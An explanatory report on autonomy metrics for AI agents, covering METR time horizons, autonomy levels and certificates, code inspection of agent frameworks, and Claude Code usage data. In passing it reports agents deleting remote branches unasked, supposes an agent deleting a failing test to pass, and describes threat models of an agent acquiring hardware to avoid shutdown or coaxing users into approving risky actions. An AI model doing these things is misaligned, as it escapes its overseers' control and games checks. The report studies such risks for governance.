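# Autonomy Metrics for AI Systems: Whether Developers and Governance Teams Can Use Them, and What They Would Need to Show

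## What an autonomy metric measures and which decisions would use it

An autonomy metric is a number or level that describes how far an AI system can act, or is allowed to act, without human direction. Some metrics come from tests. The time horizon, for example, is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Others are scales with named levels, ranging from systems that act only when a person calls on them to systems that people only watch. Others come from usage records, such as the share of sessions in which people let a system work without approving each action.

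Interest in autonomy metrics has grown because AI companies now sell systems that carry out work as well as answer questions. The people who build, buy, audit and regulate these systems have to decide how much to let them do, often before anyone has much experience with them. A metric would help if it measured the right thing, but people use "autonomy" for at least three different things, and a metric for one can be a poor guide to the others.

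### Model, harness and agent

Suppose a software company's invoices show the wrong date for customers in Australia, and an engineer asks a coding agent to fix the bug. The agent consists of a model and a harness. The model, here a large language model, takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file on its own. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and lets it act in steps. The model first outputs a request to search the code for date functions. The harness runs the search and adds the results to the model's next input. The model then outputs an edit, and the harness applies it, runs the company's tests and returns any failures. This loop continues until the model produces a final answer or the harness stops it.

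*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate such systems, found that "agent" has no standard definition and that even the leading companies stress different properties when they use the word. For measurement, it is enough to define an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses this definition in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of real-world use.

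Much of what people mean by autonomy depends on the harness, so anyone reading an autonomy figure should ask about it. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a comparison of harnesses, counts the rules for permissions, retries, timeouts and stopping as part of the harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) reports that the documentation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. Engineers at Anthropic write that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. According to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), harness code changes much faster than developers retrain models, and an update can change the available tools or the stopping rule while the model stays the same. A company that installs such an update may therefore have a different agent from the one it tested, under the same model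 name.

### Three things called autonomy

Tested autonomy is what a system can complete unaided in a controlled test. To measure it for the invoice bug, an evaluator could copy the faulty code into a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), run the agent twenty times without help, and count the runs that end with a working fix. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has published an example of such a protocol, with tasks that would take a person from a minute to several weeks. Under this protocol, evaluators should improve the agent's performance through further training, better prompts and changes to the harness until another team could not quickly do better. The computing budget for each task must be at least twice the cost of the human labour. The result is an estimate of what the system could do if somebody tried hard to make it succeed, which may be well above what it does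 for an ordinary user.

Granted autonomy is how much a system may do without human approval, whether its designers or its users set the limit. The engineer with the invoice bug might let the agent edit files freely but require her approval before it runs a command. If she drops that requirement, granted autonomy goes up, though the model and its test score stay the same. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. Anthropic describes it as a feature of a deployment, shaped jointly by the model's behaviour, the user's oversight and the product's design. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but newer users switch on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users who have completed about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%.

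The remaining sense is propensity, which is how often a system takes actions that nobody asked for or authorised when it has the chance. The agent might fix the date function and then delete an old branch of the code that nobody had mentioned. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that coding agents took actions their users had not intended, including deleting remote branches.

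The simplest measure of propensity is the share of runs that contain a violation. Lassiter and Bent list this as the policy violation rate, along with the rate at which a supervisor has to step in. They also give a risk score, which multiplies the share of violating runs by the average severity of the violations, with weights of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent with six low-severity violations in 100 runs scores 0.06 × 0.25 = 0.015. An agent with two low-severity violations and one high-severity violation in 100 runs also scores 0.015 (0.03 × 0.5), although a bank might consider one agent riskier than the other. Propensity concerns what an agent does given the chance, so a violation rate of zero is weak evidence of low propensity when the test offers no chance to commit the violation. For example, an agent cannot delete a remote branch in a sandbox that has none.

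A system can be high on one of these and low on another. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe two systems in use at their employer, the oil company ExxonMobil. One finds gaps in drilling-sensor data, diagnoses the cause and starts a repair job. It can do this from a general goal, but the company has a person approve the consequential steps because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data downstream. The other analyses field reports and runs calculations for sizing well equipment. It can plan and carry out analytical tasks, but it only advises because nobody can undo a wrong sizing decision once the equipment is down the well. The reverse also occurs. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that has only a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision. Propensity can also differ from capability. A weak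 coding agent might repair the invoice bug in five runs out of twenty and delete the failing test in four others, while a strong one might repair the bug in nineteen and change nothing else.

The literature often does not keep these meanings separate. Most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, as Lassiter and Bent note, so an "autonomy score" usually measures tested autonomy. Even Feng and colleagues, who insist on the distinction, propose checking an agent's level by starting with no help and adding more each round until the agent reaches a pass mark. That procedure seems closer to testing what the agent can do than to recording what its designers permit.

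Autonomy metrics can also be hard to compare because they measure different kinds of time. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours with a 50% success rate, while only about one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than 42 minutes. The first figure is a person's working time and the second is the model's running time, so their ratio doesn't show how much of the model's capability users let it exercise. Anthropic, which presents the two figures together, warns that they are not directly comparable.

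### Who would use a figure, and for what

The developer of a model has to decide first. METR would tie its score to four decisions: whether to hold the model's weights at all (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy), whether to use the model internally, whether to deploy it, and whether to build a larger successor. The developer needs the score before making each decision. Internal use usually begins before release, so a test in the week of the launch comes too late for it. METR designed its protocol for a small team with around a month and a few million dollars, and considers a month a reasonable delay to a deployment or a training run. The developer also needs a margin above the measured score, because other people can train published weights further and nobody can recall them. Missing a danger is therefore worse here than raising a false alarm. METR recommends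 very cautious thresholds for its first version because the test is uncertain and a developer who gets a false alarm can pause and test more thoroughly. Pausing can, however, put a company at a disadvantage when its competitors are about to release.

A customer makes a smaller and more frequent decision about what to let an agent do on the company's systems. A general score for the model is of limited use, because the customer needs to know how the agent performs on the company's own kind of work and how much harm a mistake would do. In the procedure of Zheng and colleagues, the agent's capability sets the highest level of permission the company can grant, and the company chooses a lower level if the risk is unacceptable. Whether a needless approval request or a missed danger is the worse error depends largely on whether people can reverse the agent's actions. An engineer can undo a coding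 agent's commits to a version-controlled repository, so fifty approval requests over the invoice bug would waste an afternoon and protect very little. Control commands sent to a chemical process can't be undone this way, so missing a danger there is worse. The customer can also change the decision next month, unlike a developer who publishes weights.

An auditor produces a finding that other people will rely on. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates" for this purpose. A developer submits a working agent with written evidence that it acts at a given level and no higher, and an outside body runs private tests before issuing the certificate. The auditor needs access to the agent and the test records, and a method settled in advance that a second team could repeat. Wrongly issuing a certificate is probably worse than wrongly refusing one, since customers may trust the certificate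 and relax their own checks, while a refused developer can apply again. A change to the agent's tools or surroundings can invalidate the certificate, and harnesses change often, so a slow audit may describe an agent that is no longer in use. The proposal allows quicker renewal after minor updates, but this helps only if someone can tell which updates are minor.

A regulator who sorts models into classes with different duties needs a figure that means the same thing across companies and over several generations of models. The regulator can wait longer for that figure than a customer can, but a rule is slow to correct. A missed danger leaves a risky system without safeguards, while a false alarm burdens many harmless systems at once. How to weigh these errors depends on the duty, since a needless ban does more harm than a needless registration. Anthropic advises policymakers against requiring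 people to approve every action, and would instead ask whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene. Anthropic sells agents and so has an interest in the answer, but its data give the advice some support. Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions one by one than new users do but interrupt more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%.

### Reading a score

A threshold is a value or described capability that is meant to trigger a safeguard or decision once a model reaches it. For example, a developer might decide that once a model's time horizon reaches eight hours, staff may use it internally only under monitoring. According to METR, choosing a threshold requires stating how much risk is tolerable, estimating how likely a catastrophe is at a given score, and adjusting for improvements that may come after the test.

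A confidence interval shows how much chance may have affected a result. If an agent fixes the invoice bug in 6 runs out of 10, its observed success rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval extends from about 31% to 83%. With 60 successes in 100 runs, it narrows to about 50% to 69%. (Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95 times in 100.) If the threshold is 70%, ten runs are too few to tell which side of it the agent is on, but with a hundred runs the whole interval falls just below it. When the interval includes the threshold, METR proposes that the developer either run the tasks again, with a statistical correction for the repeated attempts, or treat the model as above the threshold. The interval covers only measurement noise, and METR expects most of the uncertainty to be about whether the threshold is in the right place.

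That larger doubt is partly about construct validity, or whether a measure captures what it is named after. The length of time an agent works before it stops is an imperfect measure of autonomy because it also depends on how fast the model runs. Anthropic offers a fast mode in which the same model produces output 2.5 times as quickly, so a customer who switched it on would see shorter turns even though the agent worked just as independently. Tested scores have a similar weakness. METR concedes that the hours a task takes a person are not a great measure of its difficulty for a model, or of the capabilities that make a model dangerous.

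A test is saturated when it is too easy to show differences between strong models. If two agents both fix twenty bugs that would each take a person ten minutes, the result doesn't show which of them could do a week's work. Harder tasks would fix this, but they take a lot of work to write and check. The difficulty bands in METR's example suite went up to 256 hours, but the top two bands, from 16 hours upwards, held only one or two tasks.

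### Where opinions divide

People who accept all these terms still disagree about what to do with the figures. Some would test what a system can do under controlled conditions and attach safeguards to thresholds, so that a warning comes before any harm. Others would measure how much autonomy people grant in real use, because the same model can be closely supervised at one company and left to work alone at another. Sceptics would not base an important decision on a single number of either kind. Evidence can settle some of the questions that divide them: whether test results carry over to ordinary work, whether incidents depend more on capability or on permissions and propensity, whether a score from one harness holds in another, and whether it stays reliable once companies gain from a particular result. It is less clear that evidence can settle whether a rough figure with known faults is a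 better basis for a decision than expert judgement alone.

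## The case for a tested score with a threshold

Safeguards take time to build, so a developer that waits until a model first does something dangerous will start too late. It needs to know beforehand how close its models are to that point and how fast they are approaching it. METR argued in 2024 that developers should therefore have a continuous, evenly spaced measure of dangerous capability instead of a single yes-or-no indicator.

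One of the hardest tasks in METR's example suite requires the agent to find a vulnerability in a network, write a worm that exploits it, and turn the network into a botnet (a group of hijacked computers under one person's control). A developer that tested only this task would probably see every model fail until one succeeded, and the failures would not show whether that success was five years or five months away. A score that also covers tasks of ten minutes, an hour and a day would rise well before the first success. The developer could use that score to set its safety buffer as a distance below the danger threshold, forecast when its models would reach the threshold, and estimate how much a larger training run would raise the score.

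"Evenly spaced" means that each step up the scale should represent the same gain. The 2024 protocol tried to achieve this by sorting tasks into levels, each with tasks about four times as long as those in the level below. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level, adds the averages to get L, and converts L into a horizon of 4^L / 60 hours. For example, a model might complete 100% of the tasks in the first level (1 to 4 minutes), 94% in the second (up to about 15 minutes), 80% in the third (up to an hour), 50% in the fourth (up to four hours) and 10% in the fifth (up to sixteen hours). L is then 3.34, and the horizon is about 1.7 hours. Every level has the same weight however many tasks it holds, so adding tasks should not change a model's expected score. A developer could therefore improve the test without changing its thresholds.

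The protocol measures autonomy because METR was worried about systems that could carry out a harmful project from start to finish without a human bottleneck. Such a system would not need harmful goals of its own, since someone who had stolen its weights could give it the instructions. METR recommends separate evaluations for dangers the protocol does not cover, such as a model that gives good advice to a person who wants to cause a pandemic.

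### How METR measures a time horizon

METR later replaced the sum of levels with a fitted curve, the method behind the figures people now quote. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest are single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about 9 minutes, speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes about 8 hours, and the longest task takes around 30 hours.

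METR first needs to know how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience, gives them the same instructions as the AI agents, and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people succeed in one, two and four hours, it counts as a two-hour task. Because these people have not seen the project before, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who knew the code would probably finish sooner. If METR has no reliable timing for a task, it uses an estimate.

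The agent then attempts every task six times, within limits on time and the amount of text it can process. Software scores each attempt, and METR converts any graded score into a pass or a fail. People also review attempts that look like cheating. Similar tasks count for less, so an agent that is good at crosswords gets limited credit for solving both a small one and a larger one.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. It uses the logarithm of the human time, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from eight to sixteen. The formula is

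success probability = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The logarithms are natural ones. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half. To find the horizon for another success rate p, solve for t:

p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The method depends on human time being a reasonable guide to what is hard for a model. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, explains that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single action. Long tasks usually have more steps, and METR found that human time strongly predicts whether a model succeeds. The argument only works if the steps depend on each other. METR would treat a thousand separate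 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

### Which success rate to use

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and β is 0.6. For an 80% success rate, 1/p − 1 is 0.25. Raising 0.25 to the power 1/0.6 gives about 0.099, and multiplying that by 12 hours gives a horizon of about 71 minutes. For a 99% success rate, the same steps give about 20 seconds.

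A slope (β) of 0.6 is realistic. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for a 50% success rate and 27 minutes for 80%, which implies a β of about 0.58.

The 20-second figure is much less reliable than the 71-minute one because it is extrapolated from the curve, not based on observed failures in 1% of 20-second tasks. The extrapolation relies on success falling off in the same way at every task length, but a real agent might be almost perfect on tasks that short, or might make occasional careless mistakes at any length. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, partly because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result. For example, if one task in a hundred had a faulty scoring program, a flawless agent would score only 99%.

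The right success rate depends on the consequences of a failure and who bears them. A company that wants an agent to work without review should use the 80% horizon or something stricter, and for this model 12 hours would be badly misleading. A developer worried about misuse has reason to use 50% or even less, since an attacker can often try again and may need only one success. With a strict success rate, a model would reach the developer's threshold very late. On the same curve, a model with a 99% horizon of one hour would have a 50% horizon of about 2,100 hours, roughly a working year.

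However, retrying helps an attacker less than a 50% success rate suggests. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range that includes the model's horizon, which METR then estimated at about 2 hours 17 minutes. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at a mixed task has an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts at every task raise the share completed at least once from 50% to about 63%. If every task had those odds, the share would rise to 88%.

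The choice of success rate can also determine whether a new model looks like an advance. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50% time horizon, but its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models, as The Decoder noted. A developer whose threshold was based on the 80% horizon would have had little reason to react. The choice matters less over several generations of models, because Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons but grew similarly.

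### The series from 2025 to November 2026

When METR proposed a continuous score in 2024, it had not tested whether the score would rise smoothly as models improved. Kwa and colleagues offered the first substantial evidence that it does. Across 13 models released between 2019 and 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, reaching around 50 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability, better recovery from mistakes, and improved reasoning and tool use.

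When growth is steadily exponential, large errors in the score shift a forecast date relatively little. If every horizon were wrong by a factor of ten, the date at which models reach a given length would move by about 3.3 doublings, or just under two years at seven months per doubling. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the trend and forecast that models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. They warned that the rate could change and that the trend might not carry over to real work.

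The estimated rate did change. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the suite to 228 tasks and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only 5 of those 31 had measured human times, and the rest had estimates. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, although METR had to keep its old figures for the earliest models. The estimate fell from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024.

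The new suite also changed individual models' scores. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty. A developer with a three-hour threshold would have placed GPT-5 below it in 2025 and above it in January 2026, though the model had not changed. That falls short of the 2024 aim of improving the test without changing the thresholds.

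In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the series as it stood a month later:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

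From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling every 4.7 months. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite and METR had few left that could show its upper limit. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a METR staff member had already doubted that colleagues could write similar software tasks hard enough to measure the best agents through the end of 2026. The staff member also no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks by then.

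Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next version on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update includes tasks that METR expects to take people far longer than those in the original suite. It also includes more open-ended tasks, and models did worse where these called for judgement. The latest values are second-hand. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for the claim that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks of about a working week, and that the doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months. Both figures are provisional until they can be checked against METR's own results, and "about a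 working week" is too imprecise to compare with a threshold.

Going from 40 hours to 167 takes about two doublings, or a little over seven months at the reported rate. That would bring the one-month horizon into 2027, so the 2025 forecast was too slow if these figures are roughly right.

The doubling time may be more dependable than the time horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 3.6 months per doubling, an error of that size moves a forecast by a little over four months. That seems tolerable for planning, but the same error is a serious problem for anyone who has to decide whether a particular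 model is over a threshold today.

### From a score to a safeguard

A developer using the score has to set the threshold by working backwards from a harm. METR's example is an agent that can acquire, pay for and maintain its own computing hardware at scale, which would make it hard to shut down. Suppose the developer's threat analysts conclude that this would take a 50% horizon of at least 320 hours. (The numbers are invented.) The developer then allows for improvements that the test would miss. If better prompting and tools could double the horizon, and the next training run could double it again, the threshold should be 80 hours. Once a model reaches 80 hours, the developer must have the agreed safeguard in place, such as stronger protection against theft of the weights, before it starts the next training run.

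If the current model scores 20 hours, the threshold is two doublings away. At seven months per doubling, the developer has 14 months to prepare. At 3.6 months per doubling, it has about seven months, which is too little time to build a safeguard that takes a year. The developer therefore needs both the score and the growth rate to estimate how much time it has left, and a pass-or-fail indicator would provide neither.

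A developer whose model crosses the threshold can also pause and test more thoroughly, but METR warned that a company under pressure to proceed could design the new tests to get the answer it wants. To counter this, METR proposed scrutiny by independent experts and, where possible, the public.

An alternative to a tested score is a limit on risk itself. METR gives the example of a developer that accepts less than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe over its lifetime, which might leave less than 0.1% for the next few increases in scale. A risk threshold addresses what people care about, but to apply it the developer would have to estimate the chance of catastrophe for each model. That chance depends on who might steal the weights, how well they could use them, how creative the agents are and how quickly society would respond, and nobody can measure these in a laboratory. The estimate would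 therefore depend on the judgement of a few people, probably employees of the company that wants to release the model.

People who prefer a capability threshold still have to answer these questions, because they need an estimate of risk to set the threshold. But they answer them in advance, before anyone knows which release the answer will delay. The developer then has to run a test that it specified beforehand and that an outside evaluator can check. This is a large part of why METR wanted a protocol suitable for public commitments, with as little as possible left to the subjective judgment of a small group. It is also a good reason to prefer capability thresholds for enforcement, though it doesn't show that a given threshold is in the right place.

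The case is still weak on that point. METR wrote in 2024 that it had no general mapping from scores to safeguards that it felt able to defend. It offered only a very conservative bound. If a model's horizon was below one hour, then holding its weights, using it, deploying it or training a successor with up to four times the computing power seemed unlikely to carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. The leading models have since passed one hour. Time Horizon 1.1 put OpenAI's o3 at 121 minutes and GPT-5 at 214. The 2024 protocol calculated its score differently, but these results are far enough above one hour that the difference probably doesn't matter. The bound therefore no longer offers any reassurance about these models, although passing it does not show that they are dangerous. METR's protocol did not propose a higher threshold.

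Companies have also set thresholds that are more directly tied to the harm than a time horizon. One of Anthropic's is met when AI has doubled the overall pace of progress in AI capabilities. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company has already crossed this threshold, whereas Anthropic said only that it "may imminently" do so. A time-horizon threshold, in hours, would leave less room for such disputes, but a developer would still have to show that the hours correspond to the harm.

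## The case for measuring how much autonomy people grant

A time horizon describes how a model performs in a test, and it stays the same however a company uses the model. Two banks could use the same agent, one to draft payments that a clerk checks and the other to send payments overnight while the office is empty. The second bank runs more risk, and a more precise time horizon would not show it. People who want to measure granted autonomy accept that capability matters, but they argue that a customer, auditor or regulator usually needs to know what an agent may do before anyone can stop it, and that designers and users decide this.

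A threshold based on tested autonomy can also put agents that are about equally dangerous on different sides of the line. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* observes that the safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have treated the ability to complete certain tasks alone, such as earning money, as a sign of risk. Suppose one agent earns money unaided and another stalls until a person clicks "approve". Only the first would cross the threshold, even though anyone who wanted the money could click "approve" for the second.

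### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The user is whoever makes the request, and may be another AI agent. Their scale, like the levels of driving automation, sorts systems by what the user still does.

| Level | User's role | Who does the work | What control the user has |
|---|---|---|---|
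| L1 | Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request | Directs the whole job |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, often in parallel | Can edit the plan and take over the agent's work |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice and preferences | Can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
| L4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it is stuck or reaches a consequential action | Approves, rejects or supplies a password |
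| L5 | Observer | The agent does everything | Can read the logs and use an emergency off-switch |

To show that the level of autonomy is a choice, "Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" uses the example of one agent, with a fixed model and fixed tools, that is asked for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At L1, the agent suggests search terms while the user reads. At L2, the user hands over the reading but keeps the data analysis. At L3, the agent proposes a plan, and the user tells it to drop a step. At L4, the agent chooses the datasets and asks only for a login and a final confirmation. At L5, it delivers the finished report.

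Neighbouring levels can be hard to tell apart. An L3 agent might ask which format the user wants for a report, whereas an L4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it. An evaluator who only counted questions would record one question for each agent.

### Establishing and certifying a level

Feng and colleagues propose placing an agent on the scale through an "assisted evaluation", in which a person or another AI system stands by to help. The evaluator sets a pass mark and first runs the tasks without help. An agent that reaches the mark on all the main tasks is L5. If it falls short, the helper gives approvals and rejections in the next round, then advice, and so on until the agent passes. Reaching L1 takes five rounds, so an evaluator can save money by starting at the level they expect.

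The assigned level depends heavily on the pass mark, T. Suppose an agent completes 70% of tasks alone, 85% with approvals and 95% with advice. The same agent is L5 if T is 65%, L4 if T is 80% and L3 if T is 90%. An agent that gives its user no way to intervene is L5 by definition, but if it completes 70% of tasks and T is 80%, it would fail every round and receive no level. An evaluator could avoid this by recording when the agent stops to involve the user, whether or not it then succeeds.

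Feng and colleagues propose certificates that would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a particular combination of model, prompts, tools and surroundings. A government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a private company could issue them. The developer's evidence, called an "autonomy case", is modelled on the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting. Certificates could help a company that combines agents from several developers. A team of only L1 agents would wait for instructions that never came, while a team of L5 agents might communicate too little for anyone to steer it.

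A certificate would show that an agent asks for approval, but not that anyone reads the request. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an unsolved problem at L4 and worry that a misaligned agent could gradually talk an inattentive user into approving risky actions. Two companies with identical certificates could therefore have very different oversight.

Developers may also not get the level of autonomy they choose. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, ran 240 simulations of a beer supply chain with AI agents in charge of the companies. They wrote five prompts based on levels like those above, from one that left every decision to the user to one that let the user only watch. On an autonomy score from 0 to 1, the agents averaged 0.83, with few low scores. They take the narrow range as a sign that prompts may not fully control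 autonomy. An approval gate in the harness is more dependable because it blocks the action until someone responds, whether or not the model follows its instructions.

### Reading autonomy from the code

Because such gates are part of the harness's code, an inspector can look for them without running the agent. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried this on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source agent framework. They scored the orchestration code, which passes information between the models, tools and users, on two aspects of autonomy. Impact covers what the agent can do and where. Oversight covers how freely the agent's parts interact, when it consults a person and whether anyone can see what it is doing.

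Much of the scoring comes down to finding particular settings. AutoGen has one for human input, for example, with the values "always", "terminate" and "never". An agent set to "always" seeks input after each step, and one set to "never" does not wait for a person once it has started. Another setting determines whether code runs inside a container, which keeps it from altering the host computer. Three researchers scored each application and then agreed on a result:

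| Attribute | What counts as high autonomy | Low | Middle | High | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Can run arbitrary code | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Can reach the internet and the host computer | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | No limit on interactions between agents | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | Agents never consult the user | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0.65 |
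| Observability | No logs | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.47 |

The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Most of the applications could run any code and had agents that never consulted the user, but all kept at least some logs.

Code inspection takes few resources, carries no risk of an agent doing damage during the test, and could cover thousands of open-source projects. It can also show where developers remove a protection. For example, AutoGen runs code in a container by default, but the developers of one application, Composio, consistently overrode this default.

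The raters agreed least about actions, which strongly affect how much damage an agent could do. Developers often add their own tools or use other frameworks, so AutoGen's settings don't show everything an agent can do. The human-in-the-loop scores are also hard to interpret. Dream Team scored high and GraphRAG scored low, although Cihon and colleagues describe both applications as having one sub-agent that involves a person and others that carry out the work without one. Code inspection seems most useful as a first screen, to find agents that can run anything on the host computer without approval, but it can't show how people behave once they have the agent.

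### What people let Claude Code do

Usage records can fill part of that gap. For its February 2026 study, Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked on each turn before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was fairly stable, so the growth was confined to rare and probably ambitious uses.

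The increase was smooth, with no jump when Anthropic released a new model. Anthropic infers that capability alone did not cause it, and suggests that users also came to trust the tool, gave it harder projects and benefited from improvements to the product. It concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. The smooth curve is only modest evidence for this. Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, and users may take weeks to try a new model on larger projects, so a sudden gain in capability could also look gradual. Short turns don't show that people are holding autonomy back either, because a turn may last only 45 seconds when the user has asked for a one-line change.

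After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic's possible explanations include that the user base doubled by mid-February and that people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. Either change could shorten the longest turns without anyone becoming more cautious. If 0.1% of existing users' turns last over 45 minutes, and new users add an equal number of turns that are all shorter, the share over 45 minutes falls to 0.05% and the 99.9th percentile drops.

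In Anthropic's study, the rate of automatic approval roughly doubles by the time users reach 750 sessions. Growing trust is one possible explanation, but the users may also differ. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been readier to hand over control from the start. Anthropic also notes that some of the increase may come from people changing the default setting to suit preferences they already had. Following the same users from their first session to their 750th would help separate these explanations.

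Anthropic also used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) by agents its customers had built. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones, perhaps because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps. Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of involvement as upper bounds. But the estimates may also miss reviews that customers' staff carry out in software Anthropic cannot see.

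All of this comes from one company, and nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where people can test the results fairly easily. A later Anthropic analysis covers about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 people up to April 2026, but again only for Claude Code. A regulator would need the same records from other developers before using such figures in a general rule.

### Counting interventions

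The February study also measured how often people step in. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 in August to 3.3 in December 2025. A company can use a count like this to estimate how much staff time an agent needs. However, the average doesn't show whether the agent finished the work.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, define two measures that take completion into account. They developed them for agents under a security policy that clears some actions automatically and sends the rest to a person. If v is the number of actions in a task that need a person's approval, then

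human-intervention load = the sum of v over all completed tasks

TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v ≤ k) / (number of all tasks)

TCR stands for task completion rate. TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent completes with no human help, and as k grows the measure approaches the ordinary success rate. Here are invented results for two agents at the software company with the invoice bug:

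| Task | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the bug reports | completed, v = 0 | completed, v = 0 |
| Fix the date function | completed, v = 0 | completed, v = 0 |
| Update a software library | completed, v = 1 | completed, v = 1 |
| Email corrected invoices | completed, v = 2 | failed, v = 6 |
| Correct the customer database | completed, v = 5 | failed, v = 9 |

Agent A has a load of 0 + 0 + 1 + 2 + 5 = 8. Agent B has a load of 1, because its two failed tasks don't count. B does no better than A on any task, yet load alone makes it look far more autonomous. TCR@k avoids this mistake. Both agents have a TCR@0 of 40% and a TCR@1 of 60%. At k = 2, A reaches 80% and B stays at 60%, and at k = 5, A reaches 100%. A company whose staff can handle two requests per task should compare the agents at k = 2.

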